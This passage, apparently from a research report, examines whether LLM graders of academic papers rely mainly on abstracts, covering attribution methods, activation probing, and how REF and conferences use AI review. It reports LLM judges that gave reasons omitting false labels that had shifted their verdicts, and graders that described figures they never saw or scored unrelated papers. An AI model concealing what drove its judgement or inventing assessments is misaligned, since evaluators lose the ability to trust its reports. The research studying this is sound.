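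*TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing a model's output to passages in a long input, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the output depends on several passages together, so removing any one of them changes it, and leave-one-out works well. In the second, any one of the passages is enough to produce the output, so a passage makes a difference only when the others are absent.

Deleting a section also creates a new flaw, so a grader may mark a paper down for lacking a methods section even if it made little use of that section when it was there. One remedy is to tell the grader that the section exists but that the test leaves it out.

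### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values deal with repetition by testing each section in every possible company. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a document with k sections, the share of section i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of sections that does not include i, |S| is the number of sections in it, v(S) is the average score when the grader gets only those sections, and the sum covers every possible S. In words, the researcher adds the sections one by one in every possible order, records how much the score rises when section i arrives, and averages the rises.

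Here is an invented example on the REF's four-star scale, in which the grader always has the title:

| Sections included | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Abstract | 3.0 |
| Methods | 2.3 |
| Results | 3.0 |
| Abstract and methods | 3.1 |
| Abstract and results | 3.0 |
| Methods and results | 3.1 |
| All three | 3.2 |

Three sections can arrive in six orders. This table shows the rise that each section brings:

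| Order | Abstract | Methods | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, methods, results | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Abstract, results, methods | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Methods, abstract, results | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Methods, results, abstract | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Results, abstract, methods | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Results, methods, abstract | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

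The three shares add up to 1.2, the full rise from 2.0 to 3.2. Leave-one-out gives very different values. Removing either the abstract or the results lowers the score by 0.1, and removing the methods lowers it by 0.2. The methods therefore look like the most important section, but only because they are the one section that the others don't duplicate.

For a test of guessing, though, the Shapley value overstates what the results contribute, because half of the orders add the results before the abstract, when the grader has no other account of the findings. Once the grader has the abstract, the results add only 0.0 or 0.1. Averaging only the orders that begin with the abstract measures what the body adds beyond the summary, and gives 0.15 for the methods and 0.05 for the results. Neither calculation shows whether the grader judged the results or gave credit just for their being there.

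Shapley values are also harder to rely on when scores vary at random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) notes that their usual guarantees assume the same input always produces the same output, which isn't true of LLMs. With three sections, n runs per combination and a standard deviation of s between runs, each share has a standard error of about 0.75 × s/√n. In Langfeldt and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores for the same full text typically had a standard deviation of around 0.4. Five runs per combination would then give a standard error of 0.13, too large to confirm the methods' share of 0.2, while 30 runs would reduce it to 0.05.

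The number of combinations doubles with every extra section. Ten sections have 1,024 combinations, so running each one 30 times takes more than 30,000 requests for one paper. Researchers can save money by sampling random orders, but cruder shortcuts can be very inaccurate. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides credit for a model's summary among its source documents. Equal shares differed from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and shares based on relevance differed by more than 30%.

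### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Context attribution is cheaper when a document has many passages. The best-known version, *ContextCite* (2024), traces a statement that a model has written to sentences in the text it was given. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure, which a researcher could adapt to a score as follows:

1. Divide the document into passages.
2. Make many copies, deleting a random selection of passages from each.
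3. Score every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which passages are present.

The model has the form

score ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where xⱼ is 1 if the copy contains passage j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ estimates how much that passage adds to the score. *ContextCite* fits the weights with a technique called LASSO, which pushes small ones to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a model often relies on only a few sources for any one statement, so the number of copies can be smaller than the number of passages. A score for a whole paper may depend on many more passages, and would then need more copies.

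An ordinary linear fit to the eight scores in the invented example gives weights of 0.475 for the abstract, 0.175 for the methods and 0.475 for the results, close to the Shapley values. But it predicts a score of 3.4 for the full paper instead of 3.2, because it counts the abstract and the results separately even though they repeat each other. Comparing the linear model's predictions with the grader's scores on new copies shows whether the model is accurate enough to trust.

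Score compression is a problem here too, because the linear model has little variation to explain if a grader gives 3* to almost every copy. The probability-weighted scores that Thelwall and Yang used would help, since they can change when the printed score does not. *AttriBoT* found that smaller stand-in models produced less faithful attributions, so a cheaper grader is a poor substitute for the real one.

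Little published work applies these methods to the grading of research. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) calculates Shapley shares for LLM judges, but for items on the judge's checklist rather than passages in the document. *SC4ANM* (Wu et al., 2025) tests combinations of sections and shows which ones help predict reviewers' novelty scores, but a grader given the whole paper could still ignore an informative section.

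### Do graders neglect the middle?

A passage's influence on the score may depend on its position in the document. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may concentrate on the start and end of a long document. They cite Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which found that models often used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in between. A research paper has its abstract at the start and its conclusion near the end, so a grader may use these better than the methods and results in the middle.

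A researcher can test for a position effect by moving the same material around the document. If the same error lowers the score more on the first page than on the tenth, position matters. Moving the abstract to the middle would help show whether its influence on the score comes from its content or its position.

When reviewing conference papers, the newest models use material from well past the opening. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent GPT and Claude models to review such papers. In reviews of 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2021 to 2024 and under 30% for GPT-5, an older model.

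Human reviewers found the most weaknesses in the first five pages, where authors explain their aims and main idea. The models almost never criticised the opening pages and concentrated on the results and the appendix. They seem to accept the paper's framing and then look for technical faults, which fits the finding that bolder framing raises scores.

The size of the appendix effect calls for some caution, because Ghosh and colleagues chose recent papers with appendices of at least 15 pages, which is longer than the main text at these conferences. A reviewer who spread criticisms evenly over the pages would also draw more than half of them from the appendix. Only 14% of the weaknesses the models listed came from the appendix alone. The models also identified the section behind each weakness, and may have got some wrong. Above all, the study traces criticisms, and a model can criticise a passage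 without the criticism affecting the score.

It also reveals a technical reason a grader can neglect part of a document. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a PDF by running commands, and by default it passes only about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of each command's output to the model. If the output is longer, Codex drops the middle, and the model must request it. This limit did not cause the appendix effect, because on 100 papers more than half of the weaknesses still involved the appendix however the text was supplied. But anyone testing for a position effect should first check which text reached the model.

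### Looking inside open models

Anyone can download an open model, so researchers can examine the numbers it computes while it reads. These numbers, called activations, form a long list at each layer of the model. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict something from the activations, such as the score an expert would give.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 short summaries of news articles. Experts had already rated the summaries. They trained probes for both models on 1,280 of the expert ratings and tested the probes on the other 320. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

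For coherence, Gemma's own scores agreed with the experts at 0.50, and a probe of its activations agreed at 0.68. For Qwen, the figures were 0.59 and 0.68. For consistency with the article, Qwen's probe did better than its scores (0.69 against 0.53), but Gemma's probe did worse (0.56 against 0.64). The probes improved on the scores most for fluency, where both models' scores had agreed with the experts less than chance would. However, the instructions had told the models to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case.

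So a score can be a poor measure of what a model has detected. This could explain why the Claude models in Nguyen and Bagci's test quoted wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores. But the probes had the advantage of training on expert ratings, so they could correct for a model that was too harsh or too generous even if its activations held no more information about quality than its scores did. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test sets. And a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose a score.

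Changing the activations is a stronger test. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added surface cues to answers, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. In three open models, they identified how activations typically changed when a cue biased the score. Adding this change while a model judged an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the model judged an answer containing the cue brought back the original score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

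Their method could also help detect unfair scores. On three sets of questions that weren't used to develop it, a simple calculation from the activations could distinguish, about 82% of the time, between an answer whose score the cue had lowered and one whose score it hadn't, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. But Xu and colleagues located the bias using only cases where the score had shifted considerably, and they don't claim to have found how cues normally affect scores.

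Activation patching looks for that route. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025), which applies it to judgements of whether a document is relevant, describes the basic steps. The researcher runs the model on a clean text and on a corrupted copy, then runs the corrupted copy again with one set of activations replaced by those from the clean run. If X is the model's score, the effect is

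(X patched − X corrupted) / (X clean − X corrupted)

Suppose the clean text scores 4.0 and the corrupted one 3.0. If patching one layer raises the score to 3.8, the effect is 0.8, so that layer carries most of the information about the error.

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) patched Themis and Prometheus, two small open models trained to grade text. The corrupted texts were news summaries with one error each, such as a swapped name or a wrong tense. Early layers responded at the word containing the error, middle layers passed this information to the end of the input, and later layers turned it into a rating. Swapped names and reversed meanings lowered both models' ratings more than wrong tenses did. This is good evidence that a grader can respond to a specific defect. But Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error had changed the rating, so the results don't show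 how often the graders missed an error or why.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results also depend on the choice of corrupted text and on how the researcher measures the effect. None of these experiments involved full research papers. Outsiders also can't use these methods on closed models such as ChatGPT, which most grading studies used.

### False labels that judges rarely mentioned

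The easiest way to find out why a grader gave a score is to read its explanation. Two related studies tested whether such explanations can be trusted. They added false labels that could affect a verdict, then checked whether the model mentioned them.

In the earlier study, *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing dataset. After each pair they added labels, for example that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked again, leaving the texts unchanged.

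The study uses two rates:

- The verdict shift rate is meant to be the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap. The researchers actually calculated the difference in how often the judge chose the first text.
- The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label.

For example, GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labeled new, and in 42 when it was labeled old. This 30-point shift is a net figure, so more than 30 verdicts may have flipped, with some going the other way.

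| Preferred label | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New over old | ELI5 | 30 | 16 |
| New over old | LitBench | 16 | 4 |
| Human over LLM | ELI5 | 4 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | LitBench | 16 | 22 |
| Human over unknown | ELI5 | 7 | 3 |
| Human over unknown | LitBench | 14 | 6 |

Both models gave reasons such as clarity and completeness, and neither ever mentioned a label. The smallest shifts could be due to chance, because if four verdicts flip at random, all four will go the same way one time in eight. A shift of 16 or 30 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

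Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and to labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. These are the LitBench results for three kinds of label, with the shift in points followed by the percentage of reasons that mentioned the label:

| Judge | New over old | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
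| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

On ELI5, the date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, while verdicts shifted by 37 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. The date never appeared in the other four models' reasons, though verdicts shifted by 30 points for GPT-4o, 13 for Gemini and 37 for Llama.

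A judge can also mention a label that has no effect on its verdict. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen's reasons and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping those labels shifted their verdicts by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. None of the models mentioned gender labels, which had little effect on any model's verdicts, so leaving them out of the reasons was not misleading.

The acknowledgment rate is a slightly too strict measure because it includes the reasons given for verdicts that the label did not change. If a label changed 16 verdicts in 100, a judge that reported its reasons accurately might mention the label only 16 times. It would be better to count mentions only where the verdict flipped, but a rate of zero is too low by either measure.

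The order of the answer also matters. The judges had to give their verdict before their reason. An LLM writes one word at a time, so the verdict was already fixed when it began to explain. Graders that write their analysis first can use it when they choose the score. In Thelwall's comparison of seven sets of instructions, the set that didn't ask for reasons matched his scores by far the worst, though it was also one of the shortest.

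Even so, reasoning written before an answer may be incomplete. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models relied on hidden cues but left them out of their step-by-step reasoning. Newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

The judges in these experiments chose between short texts, and most of them are now old models. It can also be reasonable to consider a date when judging a factual answer. But a judge's explanation should mention the date if the judge considered it, and nothing suggests that the same models would give more complete explanations in an 800-word report on a journal article.

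### What graders wrote when text was missing

Reports on incomplete documents are another useful check, because readers know what the grader could not have assessed.

When Thelwall gave ChatGPT only the titles of his articles, it sometimes scored them anyway. In some reports it called its evaluation "speculative" and described what would follow if the methods were sound, but then firmly assigned a score of 3*. Anyone who extracted only the scores would not see these caveats.

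ChatGPT also gave reasons for its score for the paper on teaching methods that it had made up from a partial title. It said the paper might miss 4* because of "limited global adoption or transformative impact", a reason that could apply to almost any paper. Thelwall got similar results when he gave ChatGPT a web link to an article about Covid-19 and Twitter. It assessed an unrelated paper on image recognition, and when he repeated the request, it chose other unrelated papers before finding the right one.

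Li, Hu and colleagues, who also ran the trial with an exaggerated sentence, gave GPT-4o different amounts of a WASA 2024 paper on anonymity in decentralised computing. They asked whether the paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. With only the title, GPT-4o praised the paper for its work on recognising names in Chinese text, a topic it had taken from another paper in the same batch. With the abstract, the abstract and introduction, or the full paper, it gave essentially the same answer, based mainly on the abstract.

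One question about one paper is too little evidence for Li, Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model lacks independent judgement. The question was whether a problem is important, and an abstract is a good place to find that out. Their system also searched a database for relevant passages instead of giving the model the whole text, so the model may never have received most of the paper. The instructions told the model not to reply "I don't know", which may partly explain its mistaken answer. A question about the sample size or a proof would have been a better test of whether the model used the body of the paper.

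Alharbi had two models fill in a review form with a field for comments on figures and tables, and told them to write "not assessable" if they had no figures. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures anyway. The models could have relied on captions and the discussion of the figures in the text, but a reader would assume that they had examined the figures themselves.

The false complaints that Langfeldt and colleagues found in ChatGPT's reports on abstracts are a subtler problem than invented figures. Asking for details that the abstract leaves out is a reasonable comment on the text the model had, but ChatGPT presented its own lack of information as a weakness of the research.

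Even with full texts, the reports did not reliably explain the scores. Langfeldt and colleagues read 45 AI reports on 15 articles alongside the human reviews. One ChatGPT report gave the highest score but still recommended further analysis. In another case, the human reviewer thought the findings were useful only where the study was done. Gemini also mentioned limited generalisability, but gave it less weight than the reviewer did and praised the study for "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue".

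### What a report can be evidence for

If a grader's report includes a hard-to-guess detail that appears only in the body, such as an unusual sample size, that is good evidence that the grader received that part of the text. A common sample size can match by coincidence. False statements are also informative. For example, a complaint about missing methods that are in the article suggests that the grader didn't receive, find or understand them.

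A specific criticism can also be useful regardless of how the grader reached its score. If a grader's comments mention that 70 nurses dropped out of the sleep trial, a human assessor can check this in the methods section. General remarks about originality or rigour are much less useful, because ChatGPT can write them about an imaginary paper.

None of this shows that a stated reason affected the score, and a grader that doesn't mention the author's university or the boldness of the abstract may still have been influenced by them. To test a stated reason, a researcher has to change the fact it mentions and score the paper again. If the grader blames the dropouts for the sleep trial's low score, the researcher can edit the paper so that all the nurses stayed. A clear rise in the score, compared with a copy that has harmless edits, would support the explanation. No rise would count against it,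 unless another weakness was holding the score down or the grader gives nearly everything the same score.

Asking a second LLM whether a grader's stated reasons are correct is unreliable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests this with explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three LLM judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but their ratings were little better than chance at identifying the accurate ones. One judge did far better when asked whether changing only the facts the explanation cited would get the request approved. The researchers could verify that answer because they knew the outcome for every version of the request. The equivalent check for a grader is to change what its stated reason cites in the document, then run the grader again.

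## Which uses a score guessed from the summary can support

A grader that relies mostly on the summary may still put documents in roughly the right order. Whether that is good enough depends on how people use the scores and how much harm a wrong score can cause.

### Can a guess be a useful indicator?

Thelwall and his co-authors call the scores guesses but still see uses for them. They compare the scores with citation counts, which evaluators use as a sign of quality even though counting citations doesn't involve reading the papers. Nunkoo and Thelwall argue that ChatGPT's scores can support evaluations in the same way. Their case is strongest where the alternatives are weak. For example, a small developing country such as Mauritius may have too few senior researchers to review everything, and citation databases mostly cover English-language journals and the interests of richer countries.

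*Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (Thelwall, 2025) also describes how LLM scores differ from citations. At least some citations record that a paper helped later research, while an LLM's score has no such link to scientific progress. The score can also change with the model, so an author with 20 excellent papers according to one LLM might have only five according to next year's version.

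Thelwall and Yaghi write that scores from titles and abstracts "cannot be research evaluations", and Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not good enough to replace expert reviewers. Scores produced without examining quality can still correlate with it across thousands of articles, but they give no grounds for judging any one of them.

Yang and colleagues raised preprints' ratings by rewording them, and they say automated review should be used only if it resists such reframing. This matters most when authors can gain from a higher score, and less for a study of articles from 2010, whose authors weren't writing for an LLM.

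Dycke and Gurevych, who found no measurable effect of planted flaws on scores, favour humans and machines working together. That helps only if the two miss different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do, from a survey at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These figures reflect the opinions of people who chose to answer. The advantage of combining them would also shrink if the human reviewer relied on the abstract too.

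### Comparing large groups

Thelwall suggests average LLM scores as an extra indicator for departments, countries and journals. This is the least risky use for individual authors, and averaging removes much of the random error. For single articles, Thelwall's typical error was about half a star on the four-point scale, after rescaling. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.63. The difference between the averages of two departments with 100 articles each then has a standard error of

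0.63 × √(2/100) = 0.09

A bias shared by a whole group matters most, because averaging does not remove it. If one department trains its staff to write bolder abstracts and gains 0.2 of a star, its false lead is more than twice the standard error. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that in some REF fields, the top departments may have been more consistent at making a case for their work in abstracts than at producing better work.

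So the first test is whether the grader's group averages follow expert averages within the same field. On a similar test, the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and departmental averages varied widely by field, and was as low as 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. Ranking clinical medicine departments by those scores might have been no better than ranking them at random. Comparisons between fields need a separate check, because ChatGPT gave higher scores than the REF's experts in the health and natural sciences and lower scores in architecture and sport.

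### Flagging odd human scores

Langfeldt and colleagues suggest a second human review when the experts' score is high and the LLM's is low, or the reverse. An unnecessary review wastes only some reading time. Missing a needed one is worse, and this can happen when a reviewer has overrated a paper with a good abstract and poor methods, because a grader that relies on the abstract will probably agree with the reviewer.

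To test the flags, a department could have new experts read the flagged articles and a random set of the others, without telling them which are which. The flags work if the new scores differ from the original reviewers' scores more often in the flagged group. Langfeldt and colleagues did not run this test. From the full text, GPT-4o gave the same average score, 3.17, to one of the department's top-rated articles and one of its three lowest-rated. For at least one of them, the model's score must be far from the reviewers', but without a new reading nobody can tell which score is right.

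A related tool checks reviews instead of papers. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a 2026 trial of software that flags possible problems in human reviews of language-processing papers. The flags are suggestions, and a flagged review may have nothing wrong with it.

### Sorting submissions for closer reading

Sorting is riskier, because a low score can end an application before any expert has read it in full. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder, uses an algorithm at this stage. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes a pilot in which the algorithm detected immature proposals before peer review and suggested that a human overseer remove them. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation trained the model on successful applications from earlier years, and in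 2025 the model flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success. In a call that closed in November 2025, two human evaluators assessed whether the content was eligible, alongside the algorithm, according to fundsforNGOs.

The risk is that the algorithm flags a good proposal because its summary is poor or because it doesn't resemble past winners. A funder can measure how often this happens by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to full peer review anyway, without telling the reviewers about the flags, and counting how many would have won funding.

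Epstein and colleagues' plan to give borderline papers an extra human review is a safer kind of sorting. Every paper still gets the usual number of reviews, and the people who accept or reject papers never see the model's ranking. Mistakes are therefore cheap, but the benefit is also small. Take a conference with 30,000 papers and enough reviewers to give 30% of them an extra review:

- There are 9,000 extra reviews.
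- If the conference assigned them at random, about 2,700 would go to papers that are truly near the borderline.
- The model's choices overlapped with the true borderline group by 41%, so about 3,690 would go there, or 990 more.
- An extra review is estimated to change the decision 2.4 percentage points more often for a borderline paper than for others.

The result is about 24 better decisions (990 × 0.024), if every changed decision counts as an improvement. The 95% interval for the 2.4-point estimate is 0.3 to 4.5 points, or 3 to 45 decisions. If the model picked out borderline papers perfectly, the figure would be about 150. Before the score is used this way, a test should show that the model finds borderline papers clearly better than chance.

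### Deciding on one paper or person

An error of half a star is very large when the decision concerns one article. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.63, a rescaled score of 3.0 has a 95% range from about 1.8 to past the top of the scale. When two articles' scores differ by half a star, the lower-scoring one is better nearly three times in ten. These figures may be too favourable, because the rescaling would probably fit new articles less well.

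Thelwall considers LLMs more of a threat than a benefit for judging individual articles in hiring and promotion, at least until a system gives meaningful scores. Few users would know to average several runs and rescale the result.

Every failure matters when a score helps decide someone's career, but the grader should be tested for sensitivity first. A grader that barely lowers its score when the experiments are missing should not be used for these decisions. Those that pass should then have to pass an invariance test on documents close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording can alter the outcome.

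Langfeldt and colleagues suggest a milder use, breaking ties. The department they studied provisionally selected all its top-rated articles for the REF and needed some from the next level to fill its quota. It could start with the next-level articles that ChatGPT scored highest. However, the study can't show whether ChatGPT orders tied articles correctly, because the human ratings don't distinguish between them.

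### When authors know that the summary counts

Authors who know that scores depend on summaries have a reason to write summaries for the grader. Thelwall expects some to ask an LLM how to raise their score, which could make abstracts read more like press releases. He thinks this would mainly waste their time because peer reviewers object to unsupported claims, LLMs differ and keep changing, and evaluators might detect and penalise the practice.

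Later experiments weaken all three. Kaneko's reworded abstracts mostly kept their meaning, so they gave reviewers few new claims to reject, and part of the gain carried over to a different model. Yang and colleagues found no clean way to separate manipulation from clearer writing, so manipulation is hard to penalise. Impact case studies don't go through journal peer review.

If rewriting raised every score by the same amount, the order would not change. But some authors would exaggerate more than others. Suppose that the gains have nothing to do with quality and vary half as much as the scores did before. A correlation of 0.68 with expert scores then falls to

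0.68 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 0.61

If the gains vary as much as the original scores, the correlation falls to 0.48. It would fall further if weak papers had the most exaggerated abstracts. A correlation measured on old abstracts may therefore overstate how well the grader will do once its scores have consequences.

Instructions tailored to a particular goal can give authors an incentive to write their abstracts to fit it. When Nunkoo and Thelwall had ChatGPT score articles for their value to Mauritius, the high-scoring ones tended to mention the country or one of its important industries in the abstract. Such a mention is a sensible sign of relevance, but authors could easily add one to an abstract about something else.

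### Proposed repairs

A grader could score every paper from its abstract first, then read the full text only of papers near the borderline. The case for doing this is that full texts helped slightly in picking out borderline papers at ICLR, but the two-stage pipeline itself is untested. A paper with a superb abstract and broken methods would score well above the borderline, so the grader would never receive its full text. Random checks of papers outside the borderline group would help. Full texts also tend to get higher scores, so papers in the second stage should be compared only with each other.

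The savings would be small too, since even the elaborate AAAI-26 system cost less than $1 per paper. Human reviewing time is scarcer, so it makes more sense to give the model the body from the start and save human reviewers for difficult cases.

**Separate scores by criterion.** The best evidence for splitting up the assessment comes from the AAAI-26 system, which examines a paper in five stages and then combines the findings. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system with a single request for a review:

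| Type of error | Single request | Stage for that type | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Each stage was better than the others at finding its own type of error, which supports dividing the work. But the system could also run code and search the web, so the division may not explain the whole gain. The system also lost some of the errors in significance when it combined the findings. The test counted the errors found and didn't measure changes in scores, and separate scores can influence each other. When Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only abstracts, the marks for soundness rose as well.

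A grader can be required to quote from the body of the document. A program can then check that each quotation appears there, and a human can judge whether it supports the grader's point. Requiring quotations is untested as a way to improve scores, and Nguyen and Bagci's experiment gives reason to doubt it would work, because quoting the wrong numbers did not lead the models to lower their scores much.

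Withholding the abstract would stop a grader from relying on it. But the introduction and conclusion usually contain the same framing, so an evaluator would have to remove those too, and the grader would lose the help that an accurate summary gives in finding what matters. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring soundness from the methods and results first, and the writing afterwards, which avoids that loss. Neither idea has been tested as a repair. Running the same invariance and sensitivity tests with and without each change would show whether it works.

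### What conferences and the REF do now

AAAI-26 gave all 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review without a score, in addition to at least two human reviews. It told reviewers that the AI reviews would contain no recommendations and that only humans would decide which papers went forward. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

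The machine learning conference NeurIPS designed a more rigorous trial for 2026. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work without an LLM, with an LLM they can use freely, or with an LLM that comes with structured guidance. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. NeurIPS also offered authors feedback from a Google tool, but kept the tool out of peer review.

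The next REF will not use LLM scores. The REF 2029 team (2026) published its final guidance in November 2026 for submissions due by November 2028. The exercise's results will inform the allocation of about £2 billion a year. *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the guidance forbids panel members to upload content to AI tools or use AI to generate quality judgements. Two speakers at a universities' conference that Salmon covered expected this ban to become increasingly difficult to sustain.

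Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the REF's funders, said the exercise is "not the place to experiment" with AI, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 'not the place' to experiment with AI assessment* (2026). For later exercises, Firth wants any radically new method to be robust and to be seen as robust. She thought the second requirement could hold back AI even as models get better at evaluating research.

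The ban on panel members doesn't cover how universities choose which work to submit. Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment* describes a report led by the University of Bristol, which found that some universities already use generative AI to assess research quality, despite widespread scepticism among academics. HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF*, commenting on the same report, notes that most use of AI in REF preparation happens quietly. An LLM's score could therefore help determine which articles reach a panel that isn't allowed to use such scores. Some universities have ruled this out. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows generative AI for tasks such as modelling submissions and editing drafts, but reserves all decisions on research quality and selection for the groups responsible for the REF.
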